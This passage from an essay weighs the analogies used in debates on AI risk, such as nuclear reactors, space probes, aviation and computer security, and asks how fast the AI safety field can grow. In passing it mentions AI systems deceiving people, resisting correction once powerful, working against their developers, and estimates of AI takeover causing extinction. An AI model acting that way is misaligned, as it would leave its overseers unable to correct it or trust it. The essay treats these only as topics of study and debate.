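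The website also describes the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, used sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and the *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. This is good evidence that measurements are of little use to people who can't interpret them. However, OceanGate also ignored a mature field, since outside experts had warned it in 2018. The case therefore supports regulation at least as much as it supports pessimism about AI safety.

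The book's space probes illustrate a different worry, that people may be unable to correct a superintelligence once it is powerful enough to resist. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they can't reach it after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but they accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna and never regained contact.

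Still, Viking's lander worked for over six years, when NASA had planned for 90 days. People can get a machine right before they send it somewhere they can't follow, if they understand the destination well enough. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. With AI, too, the conditions in which mistakes are fatal might resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The probes show why that resemblance is important, but they can't tell us whether AI has it.

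Nuclear reactors show how small the margin for error can be. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Operators can control the reaction only because a small share of these neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, come out seconds late. If each generation of neutrons exceeds the last by more than roughly that margin, power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The best defence of this comparison is that self-improving AI might also go from stable to runaway before anyone could react. But the comparison then depends on AI improving very quickly, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticises the book for doing little to justify its account of how superintelligence will arrive. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl as misplaced.

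Chernobyl is also one case from a large class. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, or one every 15 years with 440 reactors running. This is a good record if people survive the accidents, but a terrible one if the first accident kills everybody, so we have to decide what an AI accident would be like before we can use the comparison.

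Computer security is probably the pessimists' best comparison. A program that mishandles one input in a trillion will almost never fail by chance, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to adopt the "security mindset", which *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* describes as going deeper than ordinary paranoia. The comparison clearly fits attacks by people trying to get past a model's safeguards. It fits misalignment less well, because attackers exist whatever a programmer does, whereas a model works against its developers only if something has already gone wrong in training.

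### The optimists' comparisons

The optimists' fullest case is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took decades to do it. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around the motors.

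They also list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. In each, they say, this competition ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. The most impressive example is aviation, where the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Brooks, a roboticist, likens today's AI to the aeroplanes of 1910, which look very dangerous in hindsight and were really only for daredevils.

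The best defence of these comparisons is that organisations usually give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A system that takes instructions absurdly literally should therefore fail early, when its mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that social media fits worst. Companies neglected safety, regulators were slow, and researchers still argue about how much harm the platforms did. In their view, transport differs because investigators can usually trace an accident to the product that caused it.

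But "regulation worked" leaves out how long it took. Boiler explosions had killed more than 2,000 people on American steamboats before Congress set up an effective inspection system in 1852, and the deadliest explosion, on the *Sultana*, came 13 years later. Investigators can also examine the wreckage after a plane crash, and an aeroplane doesn't behave better when an inspector is watching. The essay calls deception by AI "a mere engineering problem" that developers should address while they build and use a system. That may be right for today's models, but the history of aviation can't support it because aeroplanes don't deceive people.

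Optimists and pessimists both compare AI to nuclear power. Some people compare AI to nuclear weapons, which caused an arms race. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents, and that countries never raced to build unsafe power stations because they would have suffered most of the harm themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Chernobyl, an accident in the same industry. Neither use is dishonest, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of what nuclear power can teach us than a reader who saw only the other.

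The next table compares each case with AI safety in 2026, using the features from earlier sections. The last column shows which side benefits when someone leaves out the differences.

| Comparison | Features that match | Features that differ | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | A few rich patrons; quick experiments | No shared paradigm, unlike work on current models; no company controlled access to metals | Pessimists |
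| Space probes | Few funders; shared methods | The engineers own the probe; no chance to learn from a series of released versions | Pessimists |
| Nuclear reactors | Companies own what outsiders want to study; shared methods | Governments license reactors and inspect them | Pessimists |
| Computer security | Shared methods; fast feedback | Many funders; researchers can often test a product without permission | Pessimists |
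| Aviation safety | Companies own the product; shared methods | Governments pay for much of the work; investigators have a legal right to the evidence | Optimists |
| Electricity | Companies own the equipment; fast feedback | Many funders; anyone can buy and test a motor | Optimists |

Different comparisons fit the theory of aligning superintelligence. It is closer to alchemy in lacking a shared paradigm, and closer to space probes in lacking fast feedback. So optimists and pessimists may choose different comparisons partly because they are thinking of different parts of AI safety.

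### Growing a field and solving its problem

Most of these comparisons are about how hard the problem is, and they may suggest something quite different about how fast a field can grow. Alchemy is a bad precedent for solving a problem, but princes paid alchemists for centuries. Computer security employs many people partly because it has never made computers secure. Snodin and Kinniment judged that fusion research was self-sustaining by 1955, though decades later nobody had built a commercial fusion power station.

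Pessimists draw conclusions about a problem's difficulty from a field's growth when they cite the claim that demanding fields need 30 to 40 years to mature as a reason to think nobody will align AI in time. Pasteur's vaccine is one reason to doubt that inference, since it worked before the field behind it matured. Optimists make a similar inference when they treat a large output of research as progress on the hardest part of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say that safety research has produced "a great abundance of ideas" for reducing accidents, but we can't infer from the number of ideas how many will work on much more capable systems.

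*How hard a problem is alignment* uses growth in AI safety work to estimate progress. At 20% annual growth, the total work ever done would be about 2.5 times as large after five years. By the post's estimate, a job that is 10% done now would then be 25% done, and one that is 20% done would be 50% done. If growth jumped to 50% a year, the total would be four times as large, and the two jobs would be 40% and 80% done.

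This estimate treats every person-year as equally useful. If Soares is right that leading alignment researchers don't speed one another up, doubling their number might add little. If the hardest part comes last, most of the wait could still lie ahead even if the 80% figure is correct. The post itself warns of this second possibility, noting that steam-engine safety and Apollo both needed huge amounts of painstaking work near the end.

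The post's author is quite hopeful about growth. MATS, the safety fellowship, had 460 applicants for summer 2023 and more than 1,220 for summer 2024, and the author thinks a lack of money limits the field more than a lack of candidates or mentors. But the author also expects the work to be unfinished when superintelligence arrives. These views are compatible because they answer different questions, so "optimist" and "pessimist" are poor labels for people who haven't said which question they are answering.

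### Should we use analogies at all?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop using analogies to support claims about AI risk. He complained that people choose them for the image they create. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible without showing that it is likely.

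Barnett made the same point about evolution. Pessimists often say that evolution selected humans for having many descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so an AI may also end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Barnett thought how one person learns during a lifetime was at least as natural a comparison. He wanted people to argue from details of how developers build and train AI systems.

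One defender replied that the podcast on which Cotra spoke also included a harmless comparison, with Google Maps. Barnett answered that most intelligent optimists in 2024 didn't think about AI that way. If he is right, this is another unfair way to argue, because it chooses a weak comparison on the optimists' behalf.

A second critic doubted that Barnett had avoided analogy himself. Barnett had called his picture of the future, in which people deliberately shape AI systems and integrate them into society, a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. But extrapolating requires deciding which trends to extend and what counts as straightforward, and past experience with other technologies surely influences those decisions. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit. Barnett isn't neutral either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critique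 of Yudkowsky and Soares, by saying that critics think the three writers' work will destroy the world.

Barnett made an exception for analogies that serve as examples in a reference class, provided someone searches for all the relevant cases and not just those that create the desired impression. Another commenter agreed that reference classes are more systematic and so leave less room for motivated choice. But people still have to choose and weight the classes, and they can do both in a way that suits them. The commenter advised using several reference classes and seeing how much the answer changes.

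In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to make a starting estimate of the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. His classes included newly intelligent species, known threats to humanity, past inventions and defective products. The estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

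Freitas-Groff disagrees, because the spread shows what someone has to believe to get a high or low number. In his data, the effect of intelligent species on other animals raises the estimate, while asteroids, supernovas and similar threats lower it. Someone who is very worried can then explain why AI is more like the arrival of humans than like an asteroid, and that specific similarity is easier to discuss than the conclusion.

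### Checks against a convenient choice

People can make a biased choice less likely by writing down the features that matter before they name any fields. Someone who thinks access to the product is crucial, for example, would write that down, then look for every field in which companies controlled access, and would find social media research as well as aviation. This is hard because nearly everyone already knows how Apollo and Chernobyl turned out. In a stricter version, one person would write short descriptions of each field's early years without naming it, and another person would score them.

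The list also has to include cases that went the other way. An optimist who cites aeroplanes should count passenger airships, which largely disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and asbestos, which companies kept selling for decades after doctors had linked it to fatal disease. A pessimist who cites Chernobyl should count the thousands of reactor-years without a serious accident, and one who cites lost space probes should count the probes that worked. A list drawn only from famous disasters would still be biased but would look rigorous, so listing several cases, as Green and Armstrong's experts did, is not enough.

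It also helps to imagine that the past case had ended differently. If flying were still as dangerous as it was in 1910, someone who now compares AI to aviation might object that an aeroplane is a simple machine and AI is nothing like it. If so, they should raise that objection now. Similarly, someone who compares alignment to alchemy can imagine that one of the six plans had produced gold, and someone who expects AI safety to grow like bioethics can imagine that bioethics had never spread beyond a few institutes.

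People can easily cheat on this test without noticing, since nobody else can see what they would have said. The test works better between opponents. Each side could propose three past fields, and both could agree on how similar each field is to AI safety before looking up how fast any of them grew. Neither side could then drop a field because its growth was disappointing.
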